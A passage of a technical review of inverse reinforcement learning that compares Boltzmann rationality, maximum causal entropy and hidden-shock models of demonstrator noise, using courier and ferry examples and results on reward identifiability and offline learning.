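Researchers added noise to the actions of a controller that hovered optimally in a helicopter simulator, and recorded five short flights. A maximum-margin method did badly because no reward made the noisy flights optimal. The causal entropy model matched the average performance of the demonstrations, and a controller that was optimal for the reward it learned did better than the demonstrations. Because the added noise was random, we can't infer from this result how the model would handle a pilot with a bad habit.

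The principle remains in use. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to models of large populations in which each member responds to the population's overall behaviour, and justifies it as the least biased explanation of the data.

### Boltzmann choice and the Bayesian method

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the demonstrator instead of from the analyst's ignorance. They assume a person who tries to maximise reward and is more likely to choose an action the higher its optimal long-run value:

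P(a|s, R) = exp(β · Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β · Q\*(s, a′))

This is Boltzmann rationality. They describe the parameter β as the degree of confidence we have in the demonstrator's ability to choose well. They also assume that the demonstrator isn't exploring and follows the same policy throughout, which lets them treat each recorded choice as a separate piece of evidence. Multiplying the probabilities of all the choices gives P(data|R), and Bayes' theorem gives a probability for each candidate reward:

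P(R|data) ∝ P(data|R) · P(R)

The prior P(R) expresses what we believe about the rewards before seeing the demonstrations, for instance that most states have negligible rewards. With one such prior, if the demonstrator is optimal and we know the whole policy, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's algorithm returns. Their preference for small, sparse rewards is therefore equivalent to assuming that prior.

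For the courier, a flat prior gives a distribution for β × gap that centres on about 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.23, where the gap is the difference in value between the roads. With 10,000 trips in the same proportions, the standard deviation would fall to 0.023. Both figures measure uncertainty about the reward assuming the exponential rule is correct, so they don't include any doubt about the rule itself.

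Ramachandran and Amir tested the Bayesian method in simulated worlds with 10 to 1,000 states. One demonstrator was a learning program that they stopped before it had fully learned its task, and the other planned only a limited number of steps ahead. Neither followed the Boltzmann rule, but the Bayesian method still recovered better rewards and policies than Ng and Russell's algorithm. This shows some tolerance for noise that doesn't fit its assumptions, although both demonstrators were close to optimal and Ng and Russell's algorithm assumes that demonstrators make no mistakes.

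Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy give the same answer for a single, one-off choice. They differ when choices follow one another, because Q\* assumes that the demonstrator will act optimally from the next step on, while Q_soft assumes continued randomness and gives credit for it. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the difference with three equally good paths. Suppose that the courier can leave the depot by a motorway or a park road, and the park road later splits in two:

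| Route | Boltzmann rationality | Maximum causal entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motorway | 50% | 33% |
| Park road, left branch | 25% | 33% |
| Park road, right branch | 25% | 33% |

At the depot, both exits have the same Q\*, so Boltzmann choice splits evenly. In the soft equations with β = 1, the park road is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 more because it leads to two good routes. If the logged choices at the depot were split evenly, Boltzmann rationality would imply that all the routes are equally good, while maximum causal entropy would imply that the motorway is better by 0.69.

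Ziebart and colleagues consider it a defect of the Boltzmann model that equally good routes get different probabilities and that the best route may not be the most likely one. But an old problem from economics suggests that equally good options should sometimes get different probabilities. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, imagines people who are equally inclined to choose a bicycle or a pony, then offers them a second bicycle in a different colour. Half of them should still choose the pony, but the exponential formula gives each of the three equally good options a probability of one third.

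In the same way, if the park road's branches merely pass on different sides of a pond, the Boltzmann figures look right, unlike 33% for each route. But Boltzmann choice produces those figures only because the two similar routes start with the same turn. If the map showed three separate exits from the depot, Boltzmann choice would also predict a third for each route. Either way, the inferred reward depends partly on how the analyst divides behaviour into options.

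Ziebart and colleagues point out that fitting a Boltzmann-rational model can also leave an algorithm stuck at a reward that is only locally optimal.

### Noise as information the observer lacks

Economists reached the same formula without assuming that people make mistakes. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studied Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and decided each month whether to replace each bus's engine. If only mileage mattered, the optimal policy would replace every engine at the same mileage, but Zurcher replaced them at anywhere from 82,400 to 387,300 miles.

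The error term in Rust's model should stand for something that the decision-maker sees and the statistician doesn't. Zurcher had over 20 years' experience and presumably knew things about each engine that the records omit. Rust rejects simply adding a random error to the computed optimal decision, because this would imply that Zurcher doesn't optimise, which contradicts the theory's assumption that he does.

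Formally, each action a is worth Q(s, a) + ε(a), where ε(a) is a shock known only to the demonstrator, who always picks the action with the highest total. Suppose the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right:

P(ε ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−βx)),

shifted so that its average is zero. The difference between two such shocks follows a logistic distribution, so the demonstrator picks the better of two options with probability

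1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap)).

With more options, the choice probabilities follow the general exponential formula. The expected value of the best option, including shocks, is V_soft = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β · Q(s, a)). A fully rational person with hidden Gumbel shocks therefore satisfies the same soft Bellman equations as someone who enjoys randomness, and the two can't be told apart by their recorded choices.

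McFadden reports that the Gumbel distribution, which he calls the Weibull, is the only one that yields the exponential formula when shocks are independent and identically distributed. Normally distributed shocks, for example, give a slightly different curve and no convenient formula when there are many options. Rawat and Rust call the Gumbel assumption restrictive and defend it mainly because it makes the calculations much easier.

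The interpretation of the shocks matters a lot for helping the courier, though not for predicting the next trip. With a gap of 0.99 and β = 1, closing the scenic road would raise the courier's average reward by 0.27 per trip if the 27 scenic trips were mistakes. If they were responses to hidden shocks, such as a traffic jam on the fast road, closing the scenic road would lower the average by 0.31, because the courier took it on exactly the days when it was better.

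Rawat and Rust see little reason why people should value randomness for its own sake, but mention another explanation for the entropy term. If finding out which option is better takes effort, a person may sensibly settle for a rough impression. In a simple model of a single choice, this also leads to the exponential formula, with entropy measuring the effort of getting the information.

### What the formula implies about mistakes

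If we do read the randomness as error, the formula makes precise predictions about when people go wrong. With two options, the probability of choosing the worse one is 1 / (1 + exp(β × gap)):

| β × gap | Probability of the worse choice |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 27% |
| 3 | 4.7% |
| 5 | 0.7% |
| 10 | 0.005% |

Under the formula, mistakes become exponentially rarer as the gap in value between the options grows. This is plausible for someone weighing up two similar options, but doubtful for inattention, which can also occur when the stakes are high. Suppose a driver faces a choice between two options with a β × gap of 10, but is distracted 1% of the time and then chooses at random. In 1,000 choices we would expect five serious mistakes, but the formula predicts practically none. The β × gap that best fits those five mistakes is ln(995/5) ≈ 5.3, so the preference appears little more than half as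 strong as it is.

The formula also treats mistakes as independent from one step to the next. If the courier takes the scenic road with probability 27%, the probability of ten scenic trips in a row is about two in a million. Yet a courier who wrongly believes that the fast road has closed for a fortnight will produce such a run. Under Boltzmann rationality, the run can't be explained by one false belief, so it counts as ten separate pieces of evidence that the courier values the scenic road.

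The hidden-shock version has the same weakness. Rust has to assume that the unobserved shocks don't persist, apart from any link through the recorded state, which he admits is a strong assumption. But an engine with a hidden fault in March will probably still have it in April.

Most applications also use one β everywhere. Suppose a courier picks the better road 95% of the time at a familiar junction and 62% of the time at an unfamiliar one. With a single β, the reward gap between the roads must be about six times as large at the familiar junction, since ln(95/5) is about 2.9 and ln(62/38) about 0.49. But the gaps may be equal, and the courier may know one junction better. The data from a single situation determines only the product of β and the reward gap, so the wrong β can distort the inferred reward even when the exponential form is right.

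Finally, the values in the formula come from the environment's real transition probabilities, so the demonstrator must have correct beliefs about how likely each outcome of an action is. Economists call this assumption *rational expectations*. The courier in the ferry example can still be unlucky, but must know how often the ferry is late. Rawat and Rust note that methods that learn directly from recorded transitions, without estimating the probabilities, still rely on this assumption implicitly.

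### One log, several explanations

The courier's 73 fast trips and 27 scenic ones fit all of these assumptions:

| Assumption | What the log implies |
| --- | --- |
| Every choice is optimal, and the record shows everything relevant | The roads are equally good |
| Boltzmann choice | The fast road is better by about 1/β |
| Optimal choice with hidden Gumbel shocks | The fast road is better on average by about 1/β, and the courier chose correctly every time |
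| Random slips, equally likely whatever the stakes | The fast road is better, by an unknown amount |
| Two couriers with opposite, fixed tastes | One prefers the fast road and the other the scenic road, by unknown amounts |

The second and third rows use ln(73/27) ≈ 1. In the fourth, the courier picks a road at random on 54% of trips and the better road on the rest. Half of the random picks go to the scenic road, which accounts for its 27%. These percentages are the same whether the fast road saves one minute or an hour, so we can infer only which road the courier prefers.

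In the last row, the log combines trips by two people who never make a mistake. One made 73 trips and the other 27, and nobody recorded who was driving. McFadden notes more generally that one person who draws new tastes before every choice is formally equivalent to a random sample of people whose tastes differ but never change.

If the log records only how often each road was taken, more trips under the same conditions would not distinguish between these explanations, but a change in the gap in value between the roads could. If roadworks doubled that gap, scenic trips would fall from 27% to 12% under Boltzmann choice but stay at 27% under random slips.

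## How much of the reward could be recovered if the assumption were true?

Even if we knew exactly how the demonstrator chose and had unlimited records of the choices, many rewards would usually fit them. These rewards make up the *feasible reward set*. Its size depends on the behavioural model, and the harm from picking the wrong one depends on where we use the reward.

### An optimal demonstrator

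For an optimal demonstrator the set has a simple form. Let v(s) be the optimal value of state s, and let g(s, a) be the amount by which action a is worse than the best action in that state. Rearranging the equation for optimal Q-values gives

r(s, a) = v(s) − γE[v(s′)] − g(s, a),

where E[v(s′)] is the average value of the next state. The shortfall g is zero for the actions the demonstrator takes and can be any non-negative number for the others. Every choice of v and g that meets these conditions produces a reward that fits.

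Suppose a courier waits for jobs at a station or a harbour, and each hour either stays put or drives to the other place. The reward consists of four numbers, one for each action in each place. If the courier always stays when at the station and always drives there when at the harbour, the records impose two inequalities on these numbers but don't fix any of them.

If the courier can also wait at a market, one who always heads for the station may like the harbour almost as much and detest the market, or like the market almost as much and detest the harbour. Both rewards have the same optimal policy, but they rank the harbour and the market in opposite orders, which matters if the station closes. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that rewards with the same optimal behaviour can disagree in this way in every environment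 except those with one state and two actions. If the demonstrator settles ties arbitrarily, an action that never appears may be just as good as the recorded one, so the records don't even determine which policies are optimal. Records from other demonstrators, even imperfect ones, can narrow the set of possible rewards.

### A noisy demonstrator

Randomness of the right kind narrows the set considerably. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe the whole set for a maximum causal entropy demonstrator. They write λ for 1/β, so a larger λ means more randomness. By the soft Bellman equations,

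λ log π(a|s) = Q_soft(s, a) − V_soft(s), and Q_soft(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V_soft(s′)].

Substituting the second equation into the first and writing v for V_soft gives

r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

Every reward that fits must have this form. Cao and colleagues also prove the converse, that any function v whatsoever gives a reward that fits. If we define r by the formula, then

λ log Σ exp((r(s, a) + γE[v(s′)])/λ) = λ log Σ π(a|s) exp(v(s)/λ) = v(s),

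because the action probabilities add up to 1. So v solves the soft Bellman equations, which have only one solution when γ is below 1, and the resulting policy is π.

The formula is the same as for an optimal demonstrator, except that −λ log π(a|s), which we can observe, replaces the unknown shortfall. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk numbers. The policy gives only n(k − 1) independent numbers, so the n values of v remain free.

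Suppose the courier heads for the station 80% of the time from either place, with γ = 0.9 and λ = 1. Raising v by the same amount everywhere only adds a constant to the reward, so what matters is the difference d = v(station) − v(harbour). With v(harbour) = 0, three possible values of d give these rewards:

| Reward | d | Stay at station | Drive to harbour | Stay at harbour | Drive to station |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
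| Direction | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −1.61 | −0.22 |
| Place | 1.54 | −0.07 | −0.07 | −1.61 | −1.61 |
| Departure | 10 | 0.78 | 8.39 | −1.61 | −9.22 |

The direction, place and departure rewards all produce exactly the same behaviour. With the direction reward, the courier likes heading for the station. With the place reward, the courier likes being there and doesn't mind driving. With the departure reward, the courier loves leaving the station but hates the drive back.

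### Harmless until something changes

These rewards differ only by *potential shaping*, which adds γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state) to a reward, where Φ is some function of the state. Here Φ is −v. Cao and colleagues credit Ng, Harada and Russell with proving in 1999 that potential shaping never changes which policies are optimal.

The added terms cancel over time. Each step subtracts γ times the value of the next state, and the following step adds it back, so only the value of the starting state remains. Every policy that starts at the station is therefore worth exactly 10 more under the departure reward than under the direction reward, which leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. For example, the value of always staying there rises from −2.2 to 7.8, and the value of driving back and forth rises from −9.5 to 0.5.

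Skalse and Abate prove that Boltzmann rationality leaves the same ambiguity in the reward. So if either noise model is correct, any reward in the feasible set ranks all policies correctly in the environment where the behaviour was recorded.

The cancellation can fail in a new environment, because the formula contains the old environment's transition probabilities. Suppose a flood closes the road out of the station, so a courier who sets off for the harbour ends the hour back at the station. Both actions now lead to the same place, so only their immediate rewards matter. The courier would set off 20% of the time with the direction reward, 50% with the place reward and 99.95% with the departure reward.

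Rewards that depend on an action's outcome add another ambiguity. The ferry arrives early 10% of the time, which is worth 5, and late 90% of the time, which is worth −5. The courier's choices depend only on the average, −4, so they would be the same if early arrival were worth −4 + 9k and late arrival −4 − k, for any k. But if the chance of arriving early rises to 11%, the average becomes −4 + 0.1k, which depends on k. With k = 1, the original case, the ferry is still worse than the safe road, which is worth 0. With k = 1,000, the ferry is worth 96 and is the better choice.

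Skalse and Abate show that this problem is general. Under all three standard behavioural models, any change in the transition probabilities, however small, can make a reward from the feasible set lead to the wrong policy. So can any change in the discount factor, unless actions have no effect on what happens next. This is a worst case, though, and small changes cause it only when rewards are very large. If we knew that k was at most 10, for example, the more punctual ferry could gain at most 1 in value.

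### Watching under different conditions

A second demonstrator with the same reward but a different discount factor can remove the freedom. Suppose the courier has a colleague with γ = 0.5, whose log-odds of heading for the station are ln 4 − 0.4d. The colleague would head there 80% of the time with the direction reward, 68% with the place reward and 7% with the departure reward, so the colleague's records determine d.

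Cao and colleagues prove that two demonstrators in sufficiently different conditions determine the reward up to a constant. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a test that a computer can run. Let T¹_a and T²_a be the matrices of transition probabilities under action a in the two environments. Each environment gives its own formula for the same reward, with its own unknown values v¹ and v². Setting the two formulas equal gives one linear equation for each state and action. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the matrix with a row of blocks

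[ I − γ₁T¹_a   I − γ₂T²_a ]

for every action a has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. The rank counts the independent equations. There are 2|S| unknowns, and the missing one corresponds to the constant, which never affects behaviour.

The courier's two places require a rank of 3. Observing the courier both before and during the flood gives that rank, as does any difference in discount factors. Rolland and colleagues found that all 100 of their randomly generated examples, with 18 states and 5 actions, passed the rank test. So did a grid of 100 squares when 20% of moves were random in one environment and 40% in the other.

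Passing the test doesn't guarantee a precise estimate. If the colleague's discount factor were 0.89, the log odds would be ln 4 − 0.01d, so an error of 0.05 in measuring them would shift the estimate of d by 5. The theory also assumes that we know both discount factors and λ, and that r(s, a) is the same in both environments. The ferry example violates the last assumption because the average reward for taking the ferry changes with its punctuality.

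It may be hard to find two people with identical wants and different, known degrees of patience. Rolland and colleagues suggest observing one person who adapts as conditions change. A deadline can also help. In the last hour of a shift, the courier acts on immediate rewards alone, as if their discount factor were zero. Kuno Kim and co-authors proved in 2021 that behaviour up to a deadline can identify a reward that stays constant over time, provided the outcomes of actions are not random. Cao and colleagues extended the result to random outcomes. Both results require that the demonstrator can reach every state and that the actions lead to sufficiently varied paths.

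Some parts of a reward can't be recovered however many demonstrators we observe. A courier, for example, may enjoy sunshine but can't influence the weather, so none of the courier's choices reveal this preference. Rolland and colleagues prove that a reward can't be fully identified if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the actions.

This doesn't necessarily prevent prediction. If observing a demonstrator in a third environment wouldn't further narrow down the rewards that fit the first two, all of those rewards will give the right policy in the third. Rolland and colleagues provide a rank test for this too. They applied it to a model of a firm that chooses how much to invest while its productivity fluctuates. The identification matrix had a rank of 552, below the 799 required for identification, but records from two settings where productivity shocks had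 standard deviations of 0.02 and 0.04 were still enough to predict the firm's behaviour when the standard deviation was 0.6.

### Restricting the reward

Without a second environment, an assumption about the reward itself can remove the freedom. If the courier's reward depends only on the place, only the place reward fits, and an hour at the station is worth 1.54 more than an hour at the harbour. Cao and colleagues give the exact conditions under which this works. It fails, for example, when the state alternates on a fixed schedule, such as between day and night. With γ = 0.9, adding 0.9 to all daytime rewards and subtracting 1 from all night-time rewards changes no choice.

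This restriction is a substantive assumption that the data can contradict. Suppose the courier stayed at the station 80% of the time but left the harbour only 50% of the time. The choices at the station would imply d = 1.54 and those at the harbour d = 0, so no reward that depends only on the place could fit both.

Knowing the reward's features can help recover it in the same way. In the investment model, the true reward is a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment. When Rolland and colleagues limited the search to weighted sums of these three features, the same two settings were enough to identify the reward exactly, with no free constant.

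A reward that changes over time is harder to recover, because a new function v becomes free at every step. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025), in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Sparsity and Rank Priors*, choose among the candidate rewards by simplicity. One of their priors favours the reward that changes least often. Their algorithm works backwards from the end, extends each period for as long as a single reward can explain it, then starts another period. It runs in polynomial time. The other prior favours rewards built from as few features as possible, with weights that vary over time. These features aren't known in advance, and the algorithm looks for a low-rank matrix of rewards, usually by solving an easier approximate problem.

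These priors suit a courier who prefers the station in the morning and the harbour in the afternoon. But the explanation they favour isn't necessarily the true one. For example, if one unchanging reward fits the whole record, others may fit it too, and the prior for few changes can't distinguish between them.

### Choosing where to watch

Different environments reveal different parts of the reward, and *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing among them. In each of n rounds, the learner picks one environment from a fixed list and requests m demonstrations in it. The reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model with a known β.

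The method measures how strongly the demonstrator's behaviour in each environment would respond to a small change in the weights. If a change doesn't affect behaviour in an environment, as with potential shaping, demonstrations there provide no information about it. The learner first cycles through all the environments to get a rough estimate of the reward. It then picks whichever environment offers the most information about weights that are still uncertain.

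Villin and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the learned reward costs at most on the order of

d⋆ · d_U / (nm)

in any environment on the list, ignoring logarithmic factors. The cost is the resulting policy's shortfall from the best one under the true reward. The number d_U counts the independent directions in the reward weights that the listed environments can reveal together, and d⋆ is a similar number that also reflects the noise in the demonstrations. Doubling the number of demonstrations halves the bound, and a longer list of environments doesn't worsen it, though it can prolong the initial cycle. The result requires that this cycle takes up at most half of the rounds and that m isn't too large. For an environment that isn't on the list, the bound has an extra term for the directions that no listed environment reveals, and more demonstrations don't reduce it.

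In one test, the learner had ten environments of varying similarity and 100 demonstrations. Villin and colleagues then measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 new environments:

| Method | Worst shortfall (× 100) |
| --- | --- |
| Active choice from the start | 12.6 |
| Initial cycle, then active choice | 13.6 |
| Cycling throughout | 19.6 |
| Behavioural cloning in one environment | 20.0 |
| Inverse reinforcement learning in one environment | 24.4 |

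With one environment, inferring a reward did worse than copying actions, so an inferred reward doesn't automatically transfer better than a copied policy. In a test with 100 mazes, actively choosing mazes without the initial cycle took 20 demonstrations to match what cycling achieved with 100. The mazes chosen were often ones where walls blocked every goal. The demonstrator wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that all the reachable squares were equally good.

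Villin and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who departs slightly from the learner's assumptions, either by acting on a reward close to the true one or by being more random or less random than assumed. The bound then gains a term that is proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall and that more data can't remove. For an error in β, this shortfall grows at most with the square of the relative error, so its upper limit for a 10% error is about a quarter of that for a 20% error.

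But the proof covers only very small errors in the weights. With the experiments' settings, where β is 20 and each demonstration has 100 steps, the mistaken weights can differ from the true ones by only about 0.000005, while the full weight vector can have a length of 1. Larger errors may be harmless in practice, but the main experiments didn't test this because their demonstrators followed the assumed model exactly.

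The method also requires new demonstrations, so it is more useful to someone planning a dataset than to someone who already has one.

### What mistakes reveal

Villin and colleagues exclude deterministic demonstrators, who always take the same action in the same state. A very large β approximates them, but the constants in the bounds grow with β. A demonstrator who never errs also doesn't reveal how strong their preferences are. If the courier always heads for the station, the station might be better than the harbour by 0.01 or by 1,000. If the courier goes there 80% of the time and the exponential rule holds, a reward that depends only on the place must favour the station by exactly 1.54.

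For a single choice between two options with a known β, a standard calculation shows that we can estimate the gap in value most precisely when the demonstrator picks the worse option about 8% of the time. The gap has little influence on the choices of a much more random demonstrator, and a much more reliable one makes mistakes too rarely for us to measure them.

A perfect demonstrator can reveal strengths of preference if we can vary the options. For example, we could move the café closer to the optimal office worker until she switches from the doughnut. The two options are equally good at the point where she switches. Cao and colleagues cite a more general result by Amin and Singh (2016), that observing an optimal demonstrator in enough well-chosen environments identifies a reward that depends only on the state, up to its scale and a constant. Random choices can provide similar information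 within a single environment.

However, this information comes from the assumed link between mistakes and stakes, as it does in experiments where irrational behaviour is more informative than optimal behaviour. If the courier's trips to the harbour are random slips unrelated to the stakes, the 1.54 is meaningless.

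## What changes when the data is fixed and the environment must be estimated from it?

The identifiability results assume that the demonstrator's policy and the transition probabilities are known. An analyst with a fixed log has to estimate both, and can't ask the courier about an odd trip or drive down an untried road to see where it goes. This complicates most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms, which repeatedly propose a reward, compute a policy for it and check how that policy behaves. *Strictly Batch Imitation Learning by Energy-based Distribution Matching* (2020) points out that with a fixed dataset, every such check means evaluating one policy from records of another, which is itself a difficult problem.

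### Noise, short logs and unknown roads

Suppose an accurate log covers ten mornings. Each morning, the courier could take the safe road, worth 0, or the ferry, worth 5 when it is early and −5 when it is late. The courier took the ferry twice, and it was late both times, so both choices look like mistakes.

Perhaps it is, and the courier makes a mistake on 20% of mornings. This is demonstrator noise. A longer log would show the same rate, and the behavioural model has to account for it.

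The courier may instead slip on only 5% of mornings, in which case the log is unrepresentative. About 9% of ten-day logs would contain two or more slips. This is sampling error in the estimated policy, and a longer log would correct it. With the ten-day log, the courier's preference looks about half as strong as it is, because the estimated log-odds are ln(80/20), about 1.4, instead of ln(95/5), about 2.9.

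The ferry may instead be early on 40% of crossings, which makes its average value −1. A Boltzmann-rational courier with β = 1 would then take it on 27% of mornings, and two crossings would both be late 36% of the time. In this case the error is in the estimated dynamics, and only more ferry crossings can correct it, even if the dataset gains a thousand more mornings on the safe road.

Actions that never appear are harder still. Suppose the courier passed an alley five times and never took it. If we put the observed frequency of zero into the maximum-entropy formula from the previous section, its logarithm is minus infinity, so the alley seems infinitely bad. But five visits say very little:

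| True probability of taking the alley | Shortfall in long-run value (β = 1, two options) | Chance of no record in five visits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 3% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 33% |
| 1% | 4.6 | 95% |

If the courier passed the alley five thousand times without turning into it, the data would show that the courier avoids it but not where it leads. We therefore couldn't tell whether the courier dislikes the alley itself or what lies at the end of it.

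### Which rewards the data can rule in or out

*Offline Inverse RL* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) studies what a fixed dataset reveals about an optimal demonstrator who always takes the same action in the same situation. It counts a reward function as feasible if the demonstrator's policy earns the highest possible total reward from the start, so what the demonstrator would do in situations they never reach doesn't matter. But checking this means comparing the recorded actions with the alternatives, and the data may not show where the alternatives lead. Lazzati and colleagues prove that when the data has such gaps, even an unlimited amount of it does not determine the set of feasible reward functions.

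When the environment must be estimated from fixed data, more than one environment may agree with the records. A reward is certainly feasible if the demonstrator would be optimal under that reward in all of these environments, and certainly infeasible if the demonstrator would be optimal in none of them. If the demonstrator would be optimal in only some, the reward's feasibility remains uncertain.

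The office worker always walks to the café. Without discounting, her total reward is 8, which is 10 for the meal minus 1 for each of the two blocks she walks. Her log has no record of what happens after someone enters the doughnut shop. Lunch might end there, which would add 0, or the shop might have a back door to the café, which would add 10.

| Candidate reward for the doughnut | Total if she enters the shop | Verdict |
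| --- | --- | --- |
| −5 | −5 to 5 | Ruled in |
| 6 | 6 to 16 | Undecided |
| 9 | 9 to 19 | Ruled out |

Lazzati and colleagues describe "a bitter lesson" about data that comes only from a deterministic demonstrator. Every reward that such data can confirm gives the recorded action at least as high an *immediate* reward as any alternative in the same situation. This is because an untried action might lead exactly where the recorded one leads, in which case only its immediate reward can make it worse. The office worker's true reward gives −1 for walking and 6 for the doughnut, so her own records can never confirm it, however many lunches they cover. The same is true of anyone who gives up something now for something better later, which is the kind of behaviour that a learned reward should explain better than a copied policy does.

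Records of other customers would solve the problem by showing that lunch ends with the doughnut. Lazzati and colleagues accordingly use two datasets, one from the demonstrator and one from a policy that also tries other actions. Their simpler algorithm, IRLO, needs a number of exploratory trajectories of order

H³ · Z · (S_max + log(1/δ)) · log(1/δ) / ε²,

ignoring further logarithmic factors and a term for seeing rare actions at all. Here H is the number of steps, Z the number of combinations of state, action and step that the exploratory data covers, S_max the largest number of states it reaches at any one step, ε the permitted error in the estimated sets and δ the probability of failure.

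The demonstrator's own log needs to contain each situation only once, whatever the accuracy required, because the theory assumes that the demonstrator never makes a mistake. If a situation arises on 1% of trips, about 300 trips give a 95% chance of recording it at least once. But if a courier makes mistakes 20% of the time, a single visit might record a mistake, which the method would treat as the best action. The theory therefore deals thoroughly with unknown dynamics but does not account for demonstrator noise.

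With limited data, IRLO's estimated sets can still wrongly include or exclude rewards. A second algorithm, PIRLO, considers every transition model within a margin of error around the estimate. It accepts a reward only if the demonstrator is optimal under all of these models, and rejects one only if the demonstrator is optimal under none of them. With high probability, the true feasible set then lies between the two estimated sets. This adds a term that grows with H⁶ to the number of trajectories required. An analyst can also use PIRLO to check a reward produced by another algorithm, which Lazzati and colleagues tried on highway driving data.

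A follow-up, *Reward Compatibility* (2025), replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a measure of how badly a reward fits, and computes the best and worst values of that measure across the environments consistent with the data. If the doughnut is worth 6, the café walk falls short of the best policy by 0 when lunch ends at the shop and by 8 when there is a back door.

### Pessimism and what it does to the reward

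Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023), in *Is Inverse Reinforcement Learning Harder than Standard Reinforcement Learning?*, apply caution to the reward itself. They start from the formula for an optimal demonstrator, with v for the value of a state and g for an action's shortfall, and subtract a penalty b:

r̂(s, a) = v(s) − Ê[v(s′)] − g(s, a) − b(s, a)

Ê is the average under the estimated transition probabilities. The penalty is large for actions with few records and shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of records. With high probability, this penalty keeps r̂ nowhere higher than the reward r that the same v and g would give under the true transition probabilities.

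This matters because a planner seeks out high rewards, including those that are high only by mistake. Suppose r̂ never exceeds r, and the best policy for r loses at most ε in value when we score it with r̂. Let π̂ be the optimal policy for r̂ and π\* the optimal policy for r. Then

value of π̂ under r ≥ value of π̂ under r̂ ≥ value of π\* under r̂ ≥ value of π\* under r − ε.

Planning with the pessimistic reward loses at most ε. Offline reinforcement learning with known rewards relies on the same idea, and *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021) describes how pessimism removes the need for data on every state and action.

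The data does have to cover the policy under evaluation. Zhao and colleagues measure this with a coefficient C⋆, an upper limit on the average ratio between how often that policy reaches each state and action and how often the data does. If the policy goes somewhere that the data never goes, the ratio is infinite and the guarantee lapses. Otherwise the number of episodes needed for accuracy ε is at most of order

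H⁴ · S² · C⋆ / ε²,

where S is the number of states, again ignoring logarithms. They also prove that any algorithm needs at least H² · S · min(S, A) · C⋆ / ε² in the worst case, where A is the number of actions. When there are at least as many actions as states, the two bounds differ only in the power of H. Zhao and colleagues conclude that inverse reinforcement learning is not much harder than the ordinary kind.

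If the analyst sees only which actions a randomising demonstrator chose, they also assume that every action the demonstrator ever takes has at least some minimum probability. Without this assumption, distinguishing a very rare action from one the demonstrator never takes could require an enormous dataset.

A pessimistic reward suits imitation because it keeps the learner near recorded behaviour, but it is misleading as a description of what the demonstrator wants. The low reward for the alley is partly a precaution against the analyst's ignorance, so it does not show that the courier dislikes the alley.

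### Fitting a world model, then a reward

For robots and other large problems, researchers usually estimate one reward instead of a set. *When Demonstrations Meet Generative World Models* (Zeng, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this in two stages.

First they fit a model P̂ of the environment to all the recorded transitions, including those from other policies. They train several neural networks to predict the next state and define a penalty U(s, a), which is more negative where the networks' predictions are more uncertain. In the second stage, a candidate reward r_θ with parameters θ determines a policy π_θ. This is the maximum causal entropy policy in the estimated world when the reward is r_θ + U. The algorithm looks for the θ that makes the demonstrator's recorded actions most probable. The gradient it follows is

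E_demonstrator[ Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s, a) ] − E_π_θ, P̂[ Σ γᵗ ∇r_θ(s, a) ],

which for a weighted sum of features is the familiar difference between observed and expected feature totals, except that the expected totals now come from simulated trips in P̂. To save computation, the algorithm alternates between one improvement of the policy and one small change to the reward.

This gradient belongs to an approximation of the log likelihood, whose error is at most

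constant × γ/(1 − γ) × E_demonstrator[ ‖P(·|s, a) − P̂(·|s, a)‖₁ ].

The average covers only the state-action pairs that the demonstrator visits, so the world model needs to be accurate only on those pairs. Zeng and colleagues prove that, with enough records of each of these pairs, the fitted reward's log likelihood is within ε of the best attainable. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, the algorithm also can't get stuck at a poor local solution.

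The guarantee concerns likelihood. It implies that the fitted policy is close to the demonstrator's if the demonstrator follows the assumed model, but it doesn't bound the error in the reward. The direction, place and departure rewards from the previous section make the courier's log equally likely, so the guarantee doesn't help in choosing among them.

The penalty adds a difficulty because the policy depends on r_θ and U only through their sum. If the courier regularly takes a road for which the world model is uncertain, the fit will tend to raise that road's reward to offset the penalty, even though the courier may know the road well.

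Zeng and colleagues tested the method on three simulated robots, with 5,000 expert demonstrations and three sets of transition data of varying quality. The table gives average scores for two of these sets. ValueDICE is an imitation method that matches occupancy measures, and CLARE is an earlier offline inverse reinforcement learning method that also uses a world model.

| Robot and transition data | Zeng and colleagues | Behavioural cloning | ValueDICE | CLARE | Demonstrator |
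| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper, medium | 2,453 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,015 | 3,512 |
| Hopper, medium and expert | 3,347 | 2,801 | 3,073 | 3,350 | 3,512 |
| Half-cheetah, medium | 7,641 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 841 | 12,175 |
| Half-cheetah, medium and expert | 11,231 | 4,472 | 1,125 | 623 | 12,175 |
| Walker, medium | 3,989 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 237 | 5,384 |
| Walker, medium and expert | 4,201 | 2,329 | 3,191 | 959 | 5,384 |

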